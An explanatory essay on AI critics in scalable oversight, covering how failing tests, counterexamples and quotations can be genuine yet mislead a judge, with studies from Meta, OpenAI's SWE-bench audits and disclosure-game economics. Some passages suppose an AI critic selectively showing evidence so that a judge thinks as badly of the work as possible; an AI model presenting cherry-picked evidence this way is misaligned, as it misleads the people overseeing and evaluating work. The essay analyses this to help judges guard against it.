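# Misleading checkable evidence and misjudged severity in AI critiques

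## What is checkable evidence in an AI critique, and what does checking it settle?

An AI critique is a statement by an AI system, called the critic, that a piece of work has a particular flaw. The work may be a computer program, a scientific paper, a mathematical proof or another AI system's answer. The judge is the person or model that reads the critique and decides what to conclude about the work. Many critics now attach checkable evidence, which the judge can confirm without being able to assess the whole work, such as a failing test, a quoted sentence or an input that crashes a program. This evidence gives a critique far more weight than an opinion alone, but it can be genuine and still mislead the judge about the work, because the confirmed behaviour may be only a minor flaw or not a flaw at all.

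### Why people use AI critics

AI systems now produce more work, and harder work, than people can read closely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One mathematician could not referee that many manuscripts in a year.

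Software teams face the same pressure daily. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the code changes Meta's human engineers merged contained 105.9% more lines each than a year earlier, and that each developer produced 51% more changes per month. Meta attributes over 80% of the increase in changes per developer to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

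OpenAI had trained a critic for this purpose two years before. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess model output reliably. They already saw some signs of this in their own contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python. The contractors needed around fifty minutes to review one piece of code, usually a short one, and some of them did not know the library it used. By October 2025, a later AI reviewer from OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers consider this kind of work part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not fully assess unaided.

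### The premise that verifying is easier than finding

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, start from the premise that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." Finding a bug requires searching every line and imagining every input, while verifying one requires checking a single place with a single input. If judging a critique is generally easier than judging the work, a judge can supervise work beyond their own ability, provided that some critic finds the flaws and the judge recognises them when shown them. Saunders and colleagues tested this on text summaries, where people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws.

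One of their synthetic tasks, 3-SAT, is the simplest example of the premise. It gives a long logical formula made of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Finding such values can be very hard, but a critic who thinks an answer is wrong only needs to name one clause that it fails, such as "not g, or f, or a". The judge looks up the three values, sees that g is true while f and a are false, and knows that the whole answer is wrong.

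The same authors, building on earlier work on debate between AI systems, drew an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. The human stands for a machine limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem; the model stands for a machine without limits. A human who must demonstrate solutions can teach only problems in the class P, which such a limited machine can solve alone. A human who checks solutions reaches the class NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify. Adding a critic takes the pair one level higher, to problems of the form

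∃a ∀c ¬V(q, a, c)

or in words: there is an answer a to question q such that, for every critique c, the judge does not recognise c as valid. The judge computes V and nothing else. All the searching, for good answers and for damaging critiques, falls to the models. The scheme therefore needs V to be both cheap and right. In 3-SAT it is both, since the formula itself fixes what counts as a correct answer.

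Some evidence from harder material supports the premise. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. They used a stronger model's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. By that measure, between 16% and 99% of a model's answers were correct, depending on the model, while its critiques agreed with the stand-in 88 to 96% of the time, so even poor solvers were decent critics. The ranking of the eight models also barely changed when a model as weak as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, although a ranking averages over many verdicts and can stay the same despite a fair number of individual mistakes. For code, Trębacz and colleagues offer the reason that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas refuting one usually takes a few targeted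 checks.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that for today's coding agents, producing a complex solution has become easier than reliably verifying it. A test suite only approximates what the user wanted, and users often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Much of the disagreement with Saunders and colleagues disappears because the Qwen Team is discussing how to certify a whole solution, while Saunders and colleagues are discussing how to confirm one alleged flaw. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that an answer can survive every critique and still be wrong.

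But the Qwen Team's point about intent also applies to a single flaw. Whether an output is wrong depends on what somebody wanted, and a judge may not know that. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged in their list of limitations that misleading critiques of good work may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor work. For some subjects, there is also no easier question to give the judge. A critique of a plan to solve climate change may depend on economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

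### Common kinds of evidence

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim plus a "witness", an object that lets the judge evaluate the claim from a small excerpt of the work. Four kinds of witness are common.

| Evidence | What the critic supplies | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test | Code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one | Runs the test and sees whether it fails |
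| Counterexample | One case that breaks a general claim, such as a number for which a lemma is false | Works out that case |
| Reproducer | A script or input that makes the reported behaviour happen again | Runs it in the same environment and watches for the crash or the odd output |
| Quotation | A passage copied from the work | Finds the passage in the original and reads what surrounds it |

Critics often combine several kinds of evidence. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that looks for bugs in Python packages. It reads the documentation, writes down a property that should always hold, and has a testing tool generate inputs until one breaks the property. Its report contains the failing test, the failing input and a short script. One report concerned a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service that should split a dictionary (a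 table of labelled values) into chunks. Given a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one, the function returned the first entry twice and never the second, which the judge can see in one line of output.

Checking a quotation settles less, because it confirms only that the quoted text exists. The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained attaches every comment to a quoted stretch of the answer. In their example, a program should open files only inside a directory called /safedir, and it checks whether the file's path starts with that name. The critic quotes the line that does this check and objects that a path into another directory whose name starts the same way would also pass. The judge can find the line in seconds, but to test the objection, they have to try a path such as /safedir2/notes or work out how the code would handle one.

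Producing a witness can be much harder than checking one. For *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in six real Java projects, creating 1,300 cases. They told AI agents the type and location of each bug and asked for an executable witness, which is an input, with the code to run it, that makes the bug cause a crash or another observable failure. The best combination they tried, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average. A critique without a witness may therefore still be right. Unlike ordinary judges, Qi and colleagues already knew that the behaviour was a bug, because they had planted it.

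### Occurrence, flaw and severity

Outside such experiments, a judge faces three separate questions. The first is whether the reported behaviour or passage occurs, which the judge can settle by running a test or finding the quotation. The second is whether it is a flaw, meaning that it departs from what the work is supposed to do or show. To answer that, the judge needs the specification, the documentation or the intention of whoever ordered the work. The third is how severe the flaw is, meaning how much it should change the verdict on the work or the urgency of a repair. To answer that, the judge needs to know how people use the work.

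Take an invented example. A function splits a bill in whole cents among n people. Its specification says that n is at least 1, that the shares add up exactly to the bill, that no two shares differ by more than one cent, and that the order of the shares is free. Refunds count as negative bills. For a currency without cents, the function should count in that currency's own smallest unit. An AI critic files four reports, each with a failing test, or "red" test in programmers' language:

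1. For 100 cents among three people, the test demands the shares [33, 33, 34]. The code returns [34, 33, 33].
2. For n = 0, the function crashes.
3. For a refund of 100 cents among three people, each person gets back 33 cents, and one cent disappears.
4. For a bill of 3,000 yen among three people, each share comes out at 100,000 yen instead of 1,000. Yen has no cents, but the code multiplies every amount by 100 to convert it into cents.

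A judge who only runs the tests sees four equal failures, because all four behaviours occur as the critic reported. A judge who also reads the specification can dismiss the first report, because the shares can be in any order, and the second, because the specification rules out a bill with no payers. The third and fourth reports describe real flaws. One loses a cent and the other overcharges a table of diners a hundredfold, but the test results don't show this difference. How much harm each flaw does in practice also depends on how many refunds and yen bills the code handles.

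The agent that Maaz and colleagues built filed a report very like the first of these. It tested whether a function in the Python package dateutil that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For the year 2480, with the setting for the old Julian calendar, the function returned 19 April, which the test read as a Friday. Anyone who runs the script gets that result. The package's maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the two calendars differ, though they agreed that it was confusing. The script also printed the function's result under another setting, which was Sunday 5 May, but the agent did not notice that this was the same day, since 5 May in the modern calendar is 19 April in the Julian one.

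Marro and colleagues claim that once a judge has verified a witness, "the answer is genuinely incorrect". That holds under their definitions, because they require a judge who never upholds an invalid witness and who checks it against the question as well as the answer. Such a judge would have rejected the Easter report. But verifying a witness in this sense includes deciding whether it shows a flaw, and a person who only runs a script and sees the predicted output has not done that. In their experiment, the human judges had master's degrees or doctorates, could use any tool they liked, and spent about 90 hours on the task. They also kept a separate category for objections that were only about style.

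The answers to the other two questions also don't determine how severe a bug is. The dictionary function failed on any dictionary too large for a single chunk, so it failed in ordinary use. The same agent found that a random-number function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none, but its report showed this only for means of a hundred million or more. Developers accepted both reports and merged fixes, even though a user of the dictionary function would have run into trouble almost at once and many users of the NumPy function never would.

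Designers of critics have built this separation into their instructions. Saunders and colleagues had people grade each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Trębacz and colleagues multiply the probability that a finding is correct by the cost it would save, then subtract the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. By this formula, a finding that is certainly correct can still have negative value. Their example is a typo in a comment in a private research notebook.

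Maaz and colleagues wrote all three questions into their agent's instructions, as checks on reproducibility, legitimacy and impact, and told it to report only genuine, reproducible bugs. It filed 984 reports on 100 packages. The researchers dropped the fifth of reports that an AI grader had scored lowest, and two of them reviewed a random 50 of the rest. They judged 28 to be valid bugs, and only 16 of those to be worth sending to the maintainers. With a sample of 50, the true shares could be well over ten percentage points higher or lower. Before the two reviewers settled on those numbers, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

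## How can a test fail when the code is right?

A failing test shows a mismatch between the code and the test, but either could be wrong. In the first bill-splitting report, the test was wrong because it required the shares to be in a particular order, which the specification did not.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides which output counts as correct. Most software has no complete oracle, because nobody has written down what the program should do in every case. Researchers call this the oracle problem. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) distinguish what a test does on a given version of a program from what it should do there. A failure is a true positive if the test should fail and a false positive if it should pass. Running the test shows only what it does. The definitions leave open how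 to determine what it should do, since two engineers may want different things from the same program. For practical purposes, Harman and colleagues let the person who wrote a code change decide.

A critic that writes a test needs an expected result, and it often takes one from the previous version of the program. This assumes that the program's behaviour should stay the same, which is wrong when somebody has changed it on purpose. Harman and colleagues imagine a function that cannot handle a missing value, and a test that fails whenever another part of the program passes the function one. The test is useful until a programmer rewrites the function to handle missing values. After that, the unchanged test still fails in the same way, but the failure is a false alarm.

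A test can also fail on correct code because it was written from faulty code and inherited the bug. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Then they had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% correctly failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code.

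In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that this call must raise an error. The test will fail once someone repairs the fault, and that person may well conclude that the repair broke something. At the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, between 83% and 91% of such tests still passed only on the faulty code.

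### When a crash is the test's fault

No program should crash or run out of memory, whatever its purpose. Testers call this rule the implicit oracle. It covers only a narrow class of bugs, as Harman and colleagues point out, but these are among the most blatant. When a program crashes on an input it should accept, a judge usually doesn't need to know what the programmer wanted.

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so it cannot run by itself. To test it with random inputs, which is called fuzzing, someone has to write a small program, called a harness, that turns the random data into calls to the library. If the harness calls the functions in a forbidden order or uses memory it has already released, the process crashes, and the error report may point to a line inside the library even though the mistake is in the harness. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in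 *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, asked the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about collaborating on AI-generated harnesses. The maintainers' main worry was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many crash reports that looked legitimate but came from defects in the harness.

*FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that 94%, 99% and almost 100% of the crashes from three earlier tools that write fuzzing harnesses were false alarms. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), a newer agent produced 15 real crashes and 43 false ones. Many of the false crashes happened because the harness called internal functions before the library was in the state they require.

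Both remedies involve finding out the rules for using the library. Sheng and colleagues built a system that checks each harness before fuzzing starts. Its checks include whether the harness is free of bugs, calls functions in a permitted order and uses the library's public functions. Of the 42 bug reports they then submitted, maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2. The other 11 had no verdict, so the reported false-alarm rate of 4.8% could still rise. The agent in *FuzzAgent* examines crashes after they occur, which brought its false alarms down to 20%. The researchers caught 20 false alarms by reproducing the crashes themselves. In 12 of these, the agent had failed to find the rules for valid use in the documentation.

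### Meta's search for tests that fail

Most bugs make a program do the wrong thing without crashing it. It might return the wrong total or show a page to the wrong user, and only someone who knows the intended behaviour can tell. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such bugs in the code behind Meta's services. Test generators normally keep only tests that pass, which can catch later mistakes in the code. Becker and colleagues wanted tests that fail on a proposed code change, so that an engineer could fix the change before it went live.

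They call a test that fails on the proposed change a weak catch. In their study, the test also had to pass on the version before the change. A strong catch is a weak catch that should fail because the change has broken something. A computer can recognise a weak catch by running the test on both versions, but a weak catch only shows that the program now behaves differently, which is often what the programmer intended.

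The team built two workflows that take the proposed change into account. The simpler one, called "dodgy diff" after Meta's word for a code change, treats every change as if it were a bug. A language model writes tests whose results differ between the old and new versions, whether or not anyone intended the change in behavior.

In the other workflow, a model first uses the code and the change's title and summary to infer what the programmer was trying to do. It then lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each risk, it makes a deliberately broken copy of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the broken copy. The system then runs the tests on the real change and keeps any that fail. If the programmer made one of the predicted mistakes, or a similar one, these tests have a good chance of exposing it.

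Becker and colleagues counted 231 weak catches among 22,126 generated tests. The workflow that infers the intention did best. Weak catches made up 6.4% of its tests, compared with 2.5% for dodgy diff, and it produced at least one for 7.9% of the changes it wrote tests for, about twice the share for dodgy diff. Older methods, included for comparison, produced 138 of the weak catches without using any information about the change.

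From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team wrote to 41 engineers about a suspicious failure. Eight confirmed a bug, and by the team's analysis four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Two of the other four led to extra safeguards in the code, and the engineers who wrote the remaining two changes abandoned them. One sentence in the paper gives the number of catches as seven, but the abstract gives eight, which matches the stated success rate of 19.5% (8 out of 41).

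With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The observed rate also comes from failures that people had already picked out as promising, so the share of strong catches among all weak catches is probably lower. The 41 messages are not a selection from the 231 weak catches, since 202 of those catches date from a ten-day comparison in November, after the team had sent the messages.

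A year earlier, Harman and colleagues had proposed a target of 80%, or at most one false alarm for every four real bugs. The engineers at Meta got roughly four false alarms for every real bug. Becker and colleagues, whose team included Harman, still consider the result encouraging, because the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. In a blog post about the method, Meta (2026) writes that the tests "only require human review when a bug is actually caught." That is too generous, because 33 of the 41 engineers had to look at a change in which nobody then confirmed a bug.

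### Typical causes, and the question Meta asked first

The team also read 600 weak catches by hand and noted recurring patterns among the false alarms. Many involved mocks, which stand in for parts of the system that are inconvenient to use in a test, such as a database. A mock returns prepared answers, and the language models often prepared the wrong ones. The code then fails the test because it receives data that the real database would never send.

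Other tests were too strict about how the code does its work. Some required the program to call a certain function a fixed number of times, so removing a needless call breaks the test even though every result stays the same. Some required labelled values to come back in a particular order when only the values mattered. Still other tests failed because a web server was down or the program that runs the tests had broken, so those failures are not evidence about whether the change was correct.

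The usual sign of a real bug was a change in behaviour with nothing to explain it. For example, a condition that used to be true became false although nobody had edited the expression that defines it. The clearest cases were changes that the programmer described as tidying up the code without altering what it does. Given that description, any difference in behaviour is suspicious.

For most changes, the best source of the missing information was the engineer who had just written the code. Becker and colleagues therefore began by describing to the engineer how the behaviour had changed and asking whether this was expected, instead of showing them a failing test. The engineer could often answer within seconds, whereas judging the test would require reading unfamiliar code and working out what its mocks do before reaching the same question. Only engineers who were surprised by the change needed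 to see the test.

Which failures were worth reporting also depended on how long an engineer needed to judge them. An engineer can quickly say whether a condition should have switched from true to false, but takes far longer to check whether some items in a large data structure should have changed places. Becker and colleagues estimate that they could tolerate about ten times as many false alarms per real bug with the easier question. The method relies on the engineer being right, but Becker and colleagues do not report how often an engineer called a change expected and later found a bug in it.

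### Why most failures can be false alarms

Even good tests will produce mostly false alarms if bugs are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain a bug, and an AI critic writes tests for each change. The tests fail on 40 of the 50 buggy changes and on 95 of the 950 sound ones, the latter because of problems such as bad mocks and strict ordering.

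| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes have a bug, and the tests fail on 80% of the buggy changes and 10% of the sound ones. The tests then fail on 40 buggy changes and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of the failures come from a bug. A failure is eight times as likely on a buggy change as on a sound one, but there are nineteen times as many sound changes. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes had a bug, the same tests would fail on 8 buggy changes and 99 sound ones, and about 7% of the failures would come from a bug.

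The tests are still worth running. A change has a 5% chance of containing a bug before the test and a 30% chance after a failure. An engineer who examines the 135 failures finds four fifths of the bugs by checking less than a seventh of the changes. To make a single failure more convincing, the critic should mainly reduce its false alarms. If the tests caught all 50 bugs with the same number of false alarms, 34% of the failures would be real. If they still caught only 40 bugs but failed on 19 sound changes instead of 95, 68% would be real.

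Meta's team tried to filter out false alarms with three automatic assessors, which score each weak catch from −1 for a probable false alarm to 1 for a probable bug. One looks for the patterns that the engineers wrote down. Another asks a language model whether the failure is unexpected and uses the probability of its yes or no answer. The third collects ratings of high, medium or low from several models and takes the median. On the 600 weak catches, the assessors based on language models were right more than 98% of the time when they marked a failure as a false alarm.

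That figure means little because almost all of the 600 were false alarms. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that a program that rejected every failure without examining it would also have scored very high. They put more weight on the work saved. Discarding the lowest-scoring failures cut the human reviewers' reading by about 70%, and they believe this lost no real bugs.

The assessors hardly agreed on which failures were false alarms. Their agreement score was 0.01, barely above chance. Becker and colleagues suspect that each assessor notices something different, but some of the scores could also be mostly noise. There is some evidence against pure noise. For tests from the dodgy diff workflow, all three assessors predicted real bugs significantly more often in changes that never made it into the code than in changes that reviewers accepted. The difference was not significant for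 tests from the other workflow.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports a comparison that is easier to interpret, because real bugs were less rare. Researchers asked a language model directly whether each of a set of test programs had triggered a real bug. Of the programs it said had, 30.8% actually had, compared with 28.2% of the whole set, so picking programs at random would have worked almost as well. The researchers then gave the model explicit criteria and a log of each run, so that it no longer had to judge from the test alone.

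Even when a program has a bug, a failing test may not have found it, so a judge who learns of the bug cannot conclude that the test was right. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, every version that the model saw contained a planted fault. Of the tests that failed on these versions, between 86% and 89% also failed on the correct version, so the planted fault could not explain the failure. A bug-hunting critic should expect a lower share, because the model in this experiment was trying to write tests that pass, and the failing tests were its unsuccessful attempts.

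### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

People write unfair tests too, and careful screening does not remove them all. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and asks it to repair the code. The repair counts only if it passes the project's own tests, which the model does not see. Those tests come from the maintainers' original fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

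For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, three to each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One task concerned a setting that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored. To pass, a solution had to print a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact wording the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious problem, and chose 500 of the rest for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

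Eighteen months later, OpenAI looked at that benchmark again and found that many unfair tests had survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are affected.

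The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the maintainers created for their own solution. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail before the tests check what they do.

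In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description had not asked for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single problem, a missing root in certain equations. The maintainers' original change fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had flaws that fit neither group.

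OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the audit found descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour and tests that checked too little to catch incomplete repairs.

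The auditors disagreed on how many tasks were broken. In the same pool of suspicious cases, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. In the LessWrong discussion *swe bench pro is even worse*, someone who had independently audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. That estimate leaves out tests that are too lenient, which explains part of the gap. But auditors also have to judge what a reasonable programmer could infer from the description, and OpenAI's engineers did so with the test, the description and a correct solution in front of them.

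## What does one genuine counterexample prove?

If the test is sound and the behaviour it exposes is a real flaw, the judge knows that the work goes wrong in at least one place. What the judge can conclude about the rest of the work depends on what its author claimed and how the critic found the failure.

### Universal and statistical claims

A universal claim covers every case, so a single exception refutes it. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that adding two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never gives another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this sum, and it disproves the conjecture no matter how many combinations the computer tried first, because the conjecture allowed no exceptions.

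The bill-splitting function's shares must also add up exactly for every input, so one refund that loses a cent proves that the code breaks this rule.

A statistical claim is about how often something happens. If a company claims that its filter catches 99% of spam, one missed message doesn't refute the claim, since a filter that catches 99% still misses ten messages in every thousand. The miss would refute only a claim that the filter never fails. To refute the 99% figure, a critic would need a rate, such as 30 misses among 1,000 spam messages picked at random. A single exception also doesn't refute a claim that something "usually" works, or works well enough for some purpose.

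A critic can therefore refute a universal claim that the work never made. For example, a paper might report that a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average. A critic finds a patient in the data whose pressure rose by 12 points and objects that this contradicts the paper's conclusion that the drug lowers blood pressure. The critic is right about the patient, but the average already includes that patient's result. The mistake is easy to make because "the drug lowers blood pressure" can refer to every patient or the typical one. Sometimes the paper does include the words "in all patients", and then the critic has caught a real overstatement, which the authors can correct by changing a few words.

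Critics that test general properties are especially prone to this mistake, because they write the universal claim themselves. In the Easter report, for example, the AI agent supplied the rule that the date must always be a Sunday. A judge can guard against it by looking for the sentence in the work or its specification that the counterexample contradicts.

### One failure among many attempts

When the claim is statistical, the judge has to decide how much one failure should change their estimate of the failure rate. To do this, the judge multiplies the odds they started with by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

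Suppose a program fails on either 50% or 0.1% of its inputs, and a judge considers the two rates equally likely. A critic picks one input at random, and the program fails on it. This failure has a probability of 0.5 if the rate is 50% and 0.001 if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 500. The judge should now be 99.8% sure that the program fails on half of its inputs.

Now suppose the critic tries 10,000 random inputs and shows the judge one that failed. The judge sees exactly what they saw before, but the relevant probability has changed. It is now the probability that the critic finds at least one failure to show. If the program fails on a fraction f of inputs, all n attempts succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the critic finds a failure with probability

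1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With n = 10,000, this probability is about 0.99995 for f = 0.001 and even closer to 1 for f = 0.5. The critic will almost certainly have a failure to show under either hypothesis, so seeing one does little to tell us which is true.

| Random inputs tried | Chance of a failure to show, at a 0.1% rate | Chance at a 50% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
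| 10 | 1.0% | 99.9% | 100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1.00005 |

The same formula applies to cherry-picked experiments. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a researcher who tests a new algorithm many times and reports only the best result. If the algorithm is no improvement, each test still has a probability α of looking significant by luck, and the probability that at least one of N tests does so is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With the usual α of 5% and 20 tests, that is 64%. A sentence quoted from a long paper can mislead for the same reason if the critic searched hundreds of sentences for the worst one.

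The judge also needs to know how many inputs the critic tried and how many failed. If the critic adds that 10 of the 10,000 inputs failed, the judge can be practically certain that the rate is 0.1%, since a program that fails half the time would have failed on about 5,000. It also helps to know how many attempts came before the first failure. A failure on the first random input favours the 50% rate by 500 to 1. If the first failure comes on the tenth input, the two rates explain it about equally well, and if it comes on the twentieth, the 0.1% rate is favoured by about 1,000 to 1.

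These calculations assume random inputs, but a good critic rarely chooses inputs at random. It reads the code, guesses where the programmer went wrong and tries that case first, so its first attempt may find a failure that affects only one input in a billion. A judge who assumed that the input was random would greatly overestimate the failure rate. The judge therefore also needs to know how the critic chose its inputs, and if the search was targeted, even a full count of attempts does not give a failure rate.

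The arithmetic is the same even if the critic doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A bug-hunting program, for example, discards the inputs that caused no failure and reports the one that did.

### When almost every work has a flaw

The same reasoning applies to whole critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all submitted works are bad and a critic finds a flaw the judge can confirm in 95% of the bad works and 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 works, the critic finds a flaw in 475 of the 500 bad ones and 450 of the 500 good ones. A judge who knows only that the critic found a real flaw should raise the probability that the work is bad from 50% to 475/925, or 51.4%.

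The judge learns more when this critic finds nothing, but that happens for only 75 works in 1,000. Of those, 25 are bad and 50 are good, so the probability that the work is bad falls to one third.

A confirmed flaw can be stronger evidence that a work is bad when a weaker critic finds it. A critic that notices only glaring problems may find one in 40% of bad works and 5% of good ones. A confirmed flaw then raises the probability that the work is bad from 50% to 89%.

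| Critic | Finds a flaw in bad works | Finds a flaw in good works | Probability that the work is bad, after a flaw | The same, after no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, looks for anything | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Strong, looks for anything | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Strong, looks for one specified serious flaw | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

As critics improve, they find small, real flaws in nearly everything, so a judge learns less from the fact that a flaw exists. A stronger critic still helps a judge who can tell which flaws are important, because it may find every flaw a weaker critic finds and many more. But a judge who treats any confirmed flaw as a reason to reject the work will do worse as critics get stronger.

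The scheme that Saunders and colleagues compared to complexity theory uses this rule. It suits 3-SAT, where a good answer has no flaws. But even good long programs and scientific papers have some, so a strong critic would get almost all of them rejected unless the judge also requires a valid critique to be important.

The last row of the table is the exception. There, the critic looks for one serious flaw specified in advance, such as a way for a stranger to read other customers' messages. Good programs almost never have this flaw, and the 1% stands for cases that look like it but turn out to be harmless. A stronger critic finds the flaw in more of the bad programs without reporting it in many more of the good ones, so both finding it and not finding it become more informative.

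The exception holds only if the target was fixed beforehand. A critic belongs in the second row if it searches for anything at all and then describes what it found as the serious flaw it was looking for. A long list of targets is also a problem. If the critic looks for 100 specified flaws, and a good program has an independent 1% chance of containing a harmless lookalike for each, the critic would find at least one lookalike in 63% of good programs.

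### How scepticism can force full disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar situation, in which a seller cannot lie about a product but can choose which facts to mention. The first results were encouraging. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He may label a box vaguely but not falsely. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

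In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version. A salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer can't promise to ignore a report that matters to the purchase, and takes the salesman's incentives into account when drawing conclusions. Milgrom showed that in every equilibrium of this kind, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

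The proof relies on the buyer's estimates being correct on average, given what the salesman reports. If concealment led the buyer to overrate some products, it would have to lead the buyer to underrate others. But a salesman can always reveal all his data, and he would do so if concealment led the buyer to underrate his product. So concealment cannot lead the buyer to overrate any product.

Suppose a critic wants the judge to think as badly of the work as possible, and the judge knows that the critic ran 10,000 random tests and has all the results. If the critic shows one failure, the judge should conclude that the other 9,999 tests passed, because a critic with two failures would have shown both. A critic with ten failures therefore has good reason to show all ten. The judge then learns the total number of failures without having to force the critic to disclose anything.

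This result needs strong assumptions. Grossman requires that the seller cannot lie, that checking and communicating the facts cost almost nothing, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, lists three ways later economists found that full disclosure can fail: revealing a fact may be costly, which way the seller wants to push the buyer may depend on what the seller knows, or the buyer may be unsure what information the seller has.

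Limited attention also matters. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. When a critic shows three failures, the equivalent assumption is that no hidden result is worse than a failure. This is always true of tests that can only pass or fail, so the judge learns nothing from it about the failure rate.

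### Selection from a pool of known size

Knowing the size of the pool helps a judge a lot, even if the judge can see only a selection from it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared a random sample with an equally large sample that somebody had picked by taking the highest values from a larger pool. They found that the selected sample can be more informative, provided the evaluator knows or correctly anticipates the size of the pool.

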